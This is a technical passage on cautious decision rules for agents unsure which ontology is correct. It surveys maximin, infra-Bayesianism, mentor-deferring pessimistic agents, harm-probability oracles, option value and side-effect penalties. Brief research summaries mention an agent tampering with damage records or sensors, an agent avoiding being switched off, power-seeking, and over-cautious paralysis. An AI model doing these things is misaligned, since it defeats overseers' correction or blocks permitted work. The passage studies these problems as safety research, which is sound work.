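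Sides that start with lottery tickets can still agree on a definite action. In another case from the same paper, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. The agent is evenly divided between a theory that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Fully blocking one shaft saves everything in it and kills everything in the other. Partly blocking both kills all the animals, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. An even lottery between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Both sides agree to block neither shaft, because that is worth 6 + 12 = 18 on the first theory and 6 + 3 = 9 on the second.

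Rival ontologies can also disagree about whether a resource is divisible. The steward might cut four fifths of the wood and thin the rest. If A is correct, the two parts are independent and the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. If B is correct, the cutting could starve the root that also feeds the thinned part, leaving B's share worthless. Dividing the wood would therefore give B a fair share only if A were correct. Before dividing the wood, the steward has to check that, under every candidate ontology, what happens to one share will not ruin another.

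## Worst-case and other cautious rules

A steward who worries most about severe losses, such as the death of the shared root, can compare policies by their worst possible outcomes.

Two classic cautious rules are maximin and minimax regret. Maximin selects the policy whose lowest value under any candidate ontology is highest. A policy's regret under an ontology is the gap between its value and that of the best policy under the same ontology. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

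| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Lowest value | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Thin | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neglect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both rules favour light thinning. Neither uses credences, so the steward would thin even if the credence in B were one in a million. For this reason, most of the designs below include only reasonably plausible ontologies.

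### Caution still needs a common scale

Maximin compares outcomes in A directly with outcomes in B, so it needs more information than averaging does. Suppose the steward adds 11 to every mark for the organism, which changes no preference within B. Cutting is now worth at least 10 and thinning at least 8, so maximin favours cutting. Averaging would still rank the options as it did before.

Minimax regret is also unaffected by the extra 11, but it depends on the unit. If the steward divides B's marks by 10, cutting has a regret of at most 1, while thinning still has a regret of 2 under A, so the steward cuts. In general, minimax regret favours thinning over cutting when k is above 0.2, the same threshold as for averaging with equal credence in A and B.

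Regret can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the steward could clear the whole wood for timber, which is worth 20 under A and −100 under B. Thinning then has a regret of 12 under A, while cutting has a regret of 10 under both ontologies, so adding this option makes the steward switch from thinning to cutting.

### Inverse reward design and the choice of zero

An early design for cautious robots had the problem of the zero point. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The robot assumes that the designer tested the function in a training environment, and was more likely to write a function that would produce better behaviour there by the designer's true standards. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution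 over true reward functions.

In one example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava, which does not appear on the training map. Any reward or penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot remains uncertain about lava's value. It samples several possible reward functions and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. On test maps that were 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed her reward function literally.

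A landowner's instruction to maximise healthy stems could be similar evidence. If the landowner wrote it while thinking only of separate trees, it is weak evidence of what they would want for a single organism. The design also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They add that the design cannot be expected to work well unless the robot's prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward function.

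Their appendix shows that worst-case planning can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If the robot sets the value of one action to zero under every reward function, it will choose that action unless another is better under all of them. The same thing happens with the steward's marks. If cutting is set to zero, thinning is worth −2 under A and 10 under B, so its worst value is negative and the steward cuts. If thinning is set to zero instead, cutting is worth 2 under A and −10 under B, so the steward thins.

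The robot therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried its starting position, its average behaviour in training and a figure based on all possible routes. The training average worked best, which they attributed to the training and test maps being similar. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

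If the steward uses a default policy as the reference point, she can reject every policy that is worse than the default under at least one plausible ontology, and she doesn't need to find k to do so. This is because whether a policy is at least as good as the default under a given ontology does not depend on that ontology's units. But if the default is neglect, cutting and thinning both pass this test, and the steward still needs a way to choose between them.

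### Worst cases over a set of probabilities

Maximin expected utility is less extreme than maximin. An agent with an imprecise credence finds each policy's lowest expected utility across the agent's set of probabilities and picks the policy with the highest minimum. Suppose the steward's credence in A is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and k is 1. Cutting scores at least 10 × 0.5 = 5, and thinning scores at least 8 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 8.2, so the steward thins. If the range were 0.85 to 0.95, the minimums would be 8.5 for cutting and 8.1 for thinning, and the steward would cut. The rule is equivalent to ordinary averaging when the set has one member, and to maximin when the range is 0 to 1.

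An agent with a single credence may also have a reason to consider worst cases. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone 2026) considers an agent that wants the highest utility it can secure with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If a set of states contains the true state with that probability, the maximin action for the set secures at least the action's worst-case utility in the set with the same probability. Simeone proves that this method secures as much utility as any other if the agent chooses the best such set.

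If we treat the two ontologies as the states, a steward who accepts a 20% risk can consider only A and choose to cut, which gives a value of 10. A steward who accepts only a 10% risk has to consider both ontologies and choose to thin, which gives a value of at least 8.

Using a set of probabilities can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose the steward gives A a credence of exactly 1/3, while B and D, in which the wood consists of several organisms, share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. Treatment 1 is worth 9 if B or D is correct, and treatment 2 is worth 9 if A or D is correct. Each is otherwise worth 0. Treatment 1 has an expected value of 6, while treatment 2's expected value could be as low as 3, so the steward plans to use treatment 1.

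A survey then rules out D. The credence in B could now be anything from 0 to 2/3, so treatment 1 might be worth nothing. The credence in A is at least 1/3, so treatment 2 is worth at least 3. The steward switches to treatment 2, although the survey ruled out only a case in which the two treatments were equally good.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* notes that this cannot happen with a single distribution. It treats such problems as games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set, and the result depends on what the bookie knows when choosing. The steward's case is like a game in which the bookie can choose again after the survey.

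### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor, is a theory of learning and acting with sets of distributions. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a way to deal with priors that leave out the true environment. Each hypothesis can be a set of distributions, and it is correct if the world matches any one of them. For example, the hypothesis "between 10% and 50% of leaf pairs match" covers the 40% that D predicts, even if the steward has never thought of D. But the hypothesis doesn't specify what would be valuable if D were correct.

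A set can also stand in for details that a model leaves out. An ordinary model that merges the two interior positions of the robot's four-position corridor must assign a single probability, such as one half, to reaching the end in one step, while an infra-Bayesian model can allow every probability from 0 to 1. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how such simplified models can give guarantees that also hold for the detailed one. These guarantees may be weak: here the robot could be sure only that its chance of reaching the end in three steps is at least 0, although in the original corridor it is certain to get there.

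The theory also has an update rule that prevents the steward from switching treatments. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each member of the set by a scaled probability distribution λμ and a constant b. A function f that gives the total reward for each possible history then has the value

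λ · E_μ[f] + b.

When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected reward to b instead of discarding it. Let q be the steward's original credence in B, so that the original credence in D was 2/3 − q. After the survey rules out D, treatment 1 is worth 9q + 9(2/3 − q) = 6 for every q. Treatment 2 is worth 3 + 9(2/3 − q), which can be as low as 3, so the steward keeps to the plan.

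Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. In one test, the first option paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second option, which secured an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first option had paid better for a long time, since an adversary could have been using those payments to lure the agent into switching before lowering the chance of payment.

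In another test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

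| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped greatly when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, but in mostly safe worlds it made the median regret about a hundred times larger. The program handles only small problems whose state doesn't change, but the theory has also produced results about learning. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks for algorithms whose regret stays bounded whichever set-valued hypothesis in a given class is correct.

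All of this assumes a single scale of reward. The experiment specified how bad a loss of 1,000 was compared with a gain of 1, but the steward has no such figure for stems and organisms.

### Whether a rule can mix values from two ontologies

Kosoy handles ontologies by defining the utility function in the large-scale terms it needs, such as people or trees. The agent then learns finer models of how those things behave, and these models may include atoms or quarks. The agent can leave some microscopic details open without assigning them probabilities.

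In an online exchange, the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that people who reasoned this way with everyday physics would fear that any unusual experiment might destroy the world. Kosoy replied that the agent's prior would consist of more detailed versions of the large-scale model, which would rule out many microscopic possibilities.

Demski also doubted that any single hypothesis could capture how people switch between ontologies when they judge value. Kosoy answered that an agent with a prior over several hypotheses can combine them into a weighted mixture, which is itself a hypothesis.

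Demski then offered a harder case. In an ontology based on classical economics, utility belongs only to individuals, who care only about their own pleasure, and the market implicitly sets an exchange rate between them. In a hippie's ontology, people and things can have good or bad "energy". The two ontologies mostly refer to different entities, so Demski thought that a mixture would not be enough and that reconciling their values would require philosophical work, perhaps endless.

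Kosoy asked why anyone should want to reconcile these outlooks. In Kosoy's view, a theory of ideal agents does not have to explain how people combine them, because people are only partly coherent. On this view, an AI should learn from people how their preferences change instead of deriving the changes from principles of rationality.

The steward can mix A and B using any value of k, so being able to mix them doesn't determine which mixture is right. Demski is therefore right that something more is needed. Kosoy's last reply suggests looking at how the landowner's preferences would change on learning that the roots are joined. That may still not determine k if the landowner would react differently depending on how they heard the news.

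### Pessimistic agents and mentors

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that considers the worst case among its more probable world models. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models by current credence and keeps the most probable ones until their total credence exceeds a cutoff β.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of those models is highest.
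3. It decides whether to let a mentor choose the action. It picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to its credences, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if this beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if that figure is zero.

With credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, a cutoff of 0.75 keeps only A, so the steward cuts. A cutoff of 0.95 keeps both, so the steward thins, provided the marks are on a common scale. Cohen and Hutter's agent has such a scale because it observes its reward directly, as a number between 0 and 1. With rewards of this kind, Hibbard's worry about sensor tampering applies again.

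Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. Let E be an event that has never happened, μ the true world model and w(μ) the agent's initial credence in it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

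The proof uses a second model, μ_E, which matches the true model μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the agent's initial credence in μ_E divided by its initial credence in μ. No observation before E can change this ratio, so the agent always keeps μ_E if the cutoff is high enough. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Designers don't have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it.

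The cutoff β may have to be extremely high. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise the agent's credence in the true model. The theorem also assumes that the true model is on the list and that a computer can detect E within certain limits of time and memory. No practical algorithm is known for the general case.

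Later work has produced stronger performance guarantees. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that results like Cohen and Hutter's compare the agent with the mentor only from the state the agent has reached, so an agent that has already caused a catastrophe can still count as successful.

Plaut and colleagues compare the two from the same starting point instead. Their agent asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen. Its average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both fall to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent and the number of possible situations is infinite. An earlier result by Kosoy (2019) covers only a finite number of situations, but its agent can outperform a mediocre mentor that acts safely and sometimes chooses the best action.

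Learning can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on total regret after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

The method also needs a measure of similarity between situations, and which situations count as similar may depend on the ontology. Two aspen stands that look alike may need the same treatment under A but different treatments under an ontology in which only one has joined roots. A steward who judged similarity by appearance would see no reason to ask.

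### Limits on the probability of harm

Another approach is to check each proposed action and block it if the risk of harm is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, showed how to limit the risk without knowing which theory of the world is correct. The agent ranks its theories by credence and keeps theory i if

P(i) ≥ α · (the total credence in theory i and all theories ranked above it).

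It then takes the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives. If α is smaller than δ times the agent's initial credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this maximum. If B is correct and the steward's initial credence in it was 0.2, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps on a simulated machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible rules for its rewards. The machine exploded if a reward was too high. With α close to 1, the check rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so explosions were few but so were rewards. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all the theories.

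The agent started with equal credence in all 1,024 rules, so a 95% guarantee would have required an α below about 0.00005, and the agent hardly acts when α is that low.

The method can keep an agent cautious even when two theories make the same predictions. Suppose harm means damage under one theory and recorded damage under the other. No observation separates them while the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the agent keeps both theories, so it would avoid tampering with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm. Likewise, a steward who kept both B and C would refuse to fell 39 of the 40 stems if C counted this as harm, even though digging cannot show which ontology is correct.

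Probabilities of harm need no scale factors, because they run from 0 to 1 under every ontology. But someone has to decide what counts as harm under each one. Thinning is harmful under A if any value below 9 counts as harm, but not if the threshold is 5. The method also treats losing one tree the same as losing the whole wood if both count as harm.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later extended the check to unclear instructions. Its proposed Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This could protect a steward who does not know whether "help the trees" refers to stems or organisms.

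*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Its system compares the predicted probability of harm from an action with that from abstaining, and blocks the action if the difference in log-odds is above a threshold. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) Raising the risk from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.70, while raising it from 9% to 10% increases them by about 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the first action and allow the second.

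This version predicts harm by averaging over theories. If cutting is certain to cause harm under B and certain not to under A, the average risk is 0.2, while the 2024 method would give 1 as long as it kept B. The 2026 paper also proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a dangerous, coordinated way. Underestimation here is measured against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, which may differ from the truth.

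### How plausible an ontology must be

Cautious agents can become paralysed as they consider more ontologies, because adding an ontology can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it. If each new ontology ruled out a random tenth of the available policies, twenty ontologies would leave only about 12% of them. If an instruction had twenty plausible interpretations and an action had an independent 5% chance of violating each, the action would have a 64% chance of violating at least one. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful.

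A plausibility cutoff limits the paralysis, but its result can depend on how the agent divides up its ontologies, as with a fixed credence threshold. If the steward again splits B into 25 variants with a credence of 0.008 each, the 2024 harm check with an α of 0.01 drops them all, because even the first has less than 1% of the combined credence in itself and A. Cohen and Hutter's rule is less sensitive to splitting. With a β of 0.95, it keeps A and 19 of the variants.

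No cutoff protects an agent from an ontology it has not thought of. In the earlier example where D was correct but missing from the list, ten genetic tests left the steward almost certain of A. A pessimistic steward with a β of 0.9999 would then keep only A and choose to cut.

### Defaults that are safe in only some ontologies

An agent that rejects every risky action still needs a safe one to take. Simeone calls an action "safe" if it guarantees a certain level of utility in every state compatible with what the agent has observed. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) assumes that such an action is always available. Its agent has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of 0, while acting may bring a gain of up to 1 or a loss of any size. The agent can learn when to act if its inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and very unfamiliar ones are not too frequent. If every input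 is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can make its average regret fall to zero.

The steward may have no safe action. Suppose any fresh cut lets in a fatal fungus under ontology F, so cutting and thinning are both worth −5 and neglect is worth 0. Maximin over A, B and F selects neglect, although thinning is better by 8 under A and by 10 under B. If the steward also considers ontology G, in which an untended wood breeds beetles that kill every stem and neglect is worth −20, every option is harmful under some ontology. The steward then has to compare the harm from the fungus with the harm from the beetles, which again requires a common scale.

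Plaut and colleagues call the extreme version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Caution cannot help unless the agent has another source of information, such as a mentor.

Measuring harm relative to abstention can hide this difficulty. Neglecting the wood will always pass a check that counts only the extra harm from acting, even if neglect would probably kill the wood.

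Deferring to a mentor can also be safe under one ontology and dangerous under another. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything that its mentor would never do. But a landowner who believes that every stem is a separate tree would cut the old stems. If B is correct, asking this landowner for help could kill the wood.

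## Keeping options open until more is known

The steward and the landowner may both be wrong about the aspens, but the steward may not have to decide today. If the old stems stay up for another season, someone can dig down to the roots or ask what the instruction means, and the steward can then cut or thin based on what they learn. Cutting now gives up that chance. An action's option value is the extra value it has because it leaves later choices open to an agent that may learn more.

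### What an irreversible act gives up

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will be too ready to do something permanent. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a short derivation. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, which is permanent, or leave it wild and decide again later. Let G_0 be the land's later benefit if it stays wild and G_1 its later benefit if someone develops it, both uncertain.

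Suppose the planner leaves the land wild. If no news arrives before the second decision, the planner will pick whichever use has the higher expected benefit, and gets max(E[G_0], E[G_1]). If the planner learns both benefits first, the planner will pick the larger one in every case, and expects E[max(G_0, G_1)]. The option value is the difference:

OV = E[max(G_0, G_1)] − max(E[G_0], E[G_1]).

This is never negative, because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as either one. A planner who develops now gets E[G_1] whether or not news arrives, so the chance of learning can only make waiting more attractive. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

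Fisher and Hanemann illustrate option value with a wild perennial relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders might use to grow corn more cheaply. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected later benefit is $0.763 billion if the land stays wild and $3.111 billion if it is developed. But the wild plant has a one in four chance of being useful, and could be worth as much as $6.82 billion. The option value is $0.328 billion, so a planner should develop now only if the immediate gain exceeds that. A planner who looked only at the expected benefits would develop at once for any immediate gain.

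The OECD calls this quantity "quasi-option value" and lists what it requires: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

### What waiting is worth to the steward

Suppose the steward puts A and B on one scale by dividing all the marks by ten, so that the best policy under each is worth 1 and the worst 0, and keeps that scale whatever happens. Thinning now then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84, and cutting scores 0.8. As before, the credence of 0.2 in B is the 0.4 credence that the roots are joined multiplied by the 0.5 credence that, if they are, the instruction means the organism.

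| What the steward learns before acting | Expected score | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0 |
| What the instruction means | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Whether the roots are joined | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Both | 1 | 0.16 |

A root survey has a 0.6 chance of finding separate roots. If it does, the steward cuts and scores 1. If the roots are joined, the steward thins and expects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The expected score with the survey is therefore 0.96, which makes the survey worth at most 0.12. The remaining 0.04 below a score of 1 is due to uncertainty about what the instruction means. Asking the landowner after the survey is worth 0.1 if the roots are joined and nothing if they are separate, so a steward who surveys first may never need to ask.

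These gains depend on the scale factor k. In marks for stems, learning both answers is worth 2k, up to a limit of 1.6. The survey alone is worth 1.2 if k is 0.8 or more, and nothing if k is below 0.2, because the steward would then cut whatever the survey found. Free and complete information is worth having for any positive k, since a steward who acts on it gets 10 marks under each of A and B. But information is seldom free, and the steward needs a value for k to weigh a gain under B against a loss under A.

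### When delay costs too much

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of what the firm would learn. If a year's delay lowers every score by 0.1, the steward should wait for the survey. If it lowers every score by 0.14, the steward should wait only if the landowner's answer will arrive as well. If it lowers every score by more than 0.16, the steward should thin at once.

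Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on which ontology the loss from delay occurs under. Suppose the steward will learn for certain which ontology is correct, but delay destroys a share x of what the best policy could achieve. Waiting is worthwhile for x below 0.2 if the loss occurs only under A, and for x as high as 0.8 if it occurs only under B.

A positive option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. If delay lowers the score by 0.2, waiting scores 0.8 with full information and 0.64 without it. The option value is still the difference, 0.16, but acting now scores 0.84. Fisher and Hanemann explain that option value is the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait. The information may be worth less to someone who can still act now, and in this example it is worth nothing.

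The steward may also have a better option than doing nothing. Suppose the steward can thin this year and still cut next year, with a result worth 9.5 under A instead of 10. Thinning now, surveying the roots and cutting only if they are separate scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.93. This is better than leaving the wood untouched until the survey if that delay lowers the score by more than 0.03.

The case for waiting weakens further if the agent can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the planner did. A steward who can learn about the roots only by cutting a few stems and watching their neighbours will learn nothing by leaving every stem alone. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognized,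 but that it also fails for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Flexibility when future tastes are unknown

Arrow and Fisher's planner is unsure about facts. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and one option from that set later, as when someone reserves a table at a restaurant before choosing a dish. Such a person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every set at least as good as any smaller set it contains. They may even prefer two sets combined to either one alone, which would make no sense if they already knew which option they would pick.

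We can explain this preference by supposing that the person is unsure of their own future tastes. If taste s has probability q_s and gives option x a utility of u_s(x), the value of a set M is

W(M) = Σ q_s · (the highest u_s(x) among the options x in M), summing over all tastes s.

If the steward will learn everything before choosing, the set {cut} is worth 0.8, {thin} is worth 0.84 and {cut, thin} is worth 1. The same formula applies whether the steward is waiting for a fact about roots or for the landowner to decide what matters.

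However, preferences between sets do not reveal the probabilities, because doubling q_s and halving u_s leaves every W(M) unchanged. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing versions of the theory therefore cannot separate beliefs from tastes. To separate them, the paper lets choices between sets depend on information. An agent with rival ontologies has the same difficulty, since its score depends on credence and scale factor only through their product.

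Kreps later reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended it in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. A person who cannot list what might happen can still want room to respond, so the theory suits an agent that suspects its list of ontologies has gaps. A steward who has never thought of ontology D, in which the wood is several organisms, could still have a reason to leave the stems standing. But the theory derives its model from preferences a person already has, so it does not determine how much the steward should give up for protection against the unknown.

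### Reversible in one ontology, permanent in another

An agent that wants to keep its options open has to know which acts are reversible, and its ontologies may disagree about which those are. Suppose seedlings fill the gaps within thirty years of a cut, even if the cut has killed an old shared root. Under A, the steward has restored the stand, because it has as many healthy stems as before. Under B, the organism is dead and others have taken its place.

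Conversely, an action can be reversible under B but irreversible under C. If someone fells 39 of the 40 stems in the grove and the root sends up new ones, the organism recovers completely under B. Under a version of C in which each particular tree matters, and not just the number of trees, the felling destroys 39 irreplaceable things.

Policies are common to all ontologies, so we can define the loss of options without comparing states. Let L_i(a) be the highest value under ontology i that the agent could still achieve after waiting, minus the highest it could still achieve after act a. If delay itself costs nothing, the steward's first acts have these losses:

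| First act | Loss of options in A | Loss of options in B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Thin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cut | 0 | 10 |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) considers what happens when a language-model agent using software tools receives new instructions in the middle of a task. It sorts the agent's earlier actions into those that changed nothing, those the agent can exactly undo, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those for which no compensation exists. Cutting belongs in the third class under A, where the steward can replant, and in the fourth under B.

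Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, have tool designers declare each tool's effect. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but they class it as irreversible because people have read the message. If the ontology contained only mailboxes, deleting the message would restore everything. A label therefore protects only what the designer thought of. It also has to affect the agent's behavior. Models trained without seeing the labels learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of familiar tools, and they lost much of this habit with new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

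### Relative reachability

Before language models became the usual basis for agents, researchers looked for a general measure of lost options that nobody would have to write by hand for each task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, based theirs on which states an agent can still get to. For any two states x and y, define

Reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves,

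where N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the best available chance of ever getting from x to y. The penalty for being in state c instead of a baseline state b is

d(c, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(b, s) − Reach(c, s), 0), summing over all states s in S.

The agent subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a constant, from its task reward. The constant lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for that is large, while still walking around a vase.

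An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking one vase and breaking a hundred earned the same maximum penalty. In a small simulated world, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner or to a place where it could move the box again. Neither push allowed an exact return to the start, so the earlier measure penalised both equally, and the agent chose the corner. That agent scored 0 on a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible, while agents using relative reachability scored close to 1.

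The choice of baseline also matters. In another simulated world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. An agent that compared the present with the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because eating it was irreversible. When the baseline was instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not intervened. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the future consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that step.

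### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their agent has a main reward r and a set of auxiliary goals. Let Q_j(s, a) be the total future reward it could earn for goal j by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

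r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_j(s, a) − Q_j(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_j(s, ∅), summing over all auxiliary goals j.

The constant λ sets how cautious the agent is. The agent's designers do not have to include the goal they want in the auxiliary set. Pouring paint on a factory floor makes many goals harder to achieve, so a penalty based on arbitrary goals may also protect the intended one. In one test, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner.

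The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to achieve nearly every goal. Turner and colleagues tested seven agents in five small worlds, and only the one using the full version of their method behaved well in all five. Relative reachability failed in two, including the one with an off-switch, although they expected it to pass with the same design choices as their own method. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scaled the method to large levels based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

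Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, connected this work to option value. Their agent does not know its true goal but will hear it later, like a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before its first customer arrives. If the agent has a probability p of hearing the goal at each step, its best behaviour until then is to maximize, with suitable discounting of the future,

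(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*_R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*_R(s) is the most the agent could achieve from s if it knew that R was its goal, and both averages run over possible goals. The second term is an average of maxima, like E[max(G_0, G_1)].

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation by revealing a new goal after ten steps. In the world with the box, the cautious agent did better than an ordinary one on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world where the danger was bumping into a person, it did better on only 493, and they could not explain the difference. For the designers' intended goal, the cautious agent led by 472 points in the first world and 495 in the second. For the exact opposite of that goal, it trailed by only 2 points in the first world and 20 in the second.

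### Whether a measure in one ontology protects value in another

All these goals are functions on a single set of states. Suppose the steward computes relative reachability in A, whose states are an old stand, a thinned stand and a young stand. Stems regrow, so each state is reachable from every other, and with γ equal to 1 the penalty for cutting is 0. Suppose B's states are a living root with all its stems, a living root with fewer stems, and a dead root. All three are reachable from the first, but only the third is reachable after cutting has killed the root, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3. A steward who used only A's measure would incur no penalty for killing the organism.

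Random goals do not solve this, because goals defined over A's states cannot depend on whether the old root is alive, however many the steward generates. Preserving every option in A is guaranteed to preserve B's value only if A's states determine everything that B's utility depends on and A is right about what the agent can reach.

Designers can instead define auxiliary goals by observations, which all the ontologies share. "See a full green canopy" is achievable after cutting whether or not the roots are joined, so it gives no protection. "Dig and find a living old root" has a 0.4 chance of being achievable if the steward waits and no chance after a cut that kills any shared root. These are probabilities, so the steward can average them without scale factors. The penalty will still miss differences that nobody can observe, such as the one between B and C. It also depends on which observations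 the designers choose. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how the auxiliary goal in the Game of Life experiments came from a learned encoding of what the agent saw. Such an encoding may leave out whatever turns out to matter.

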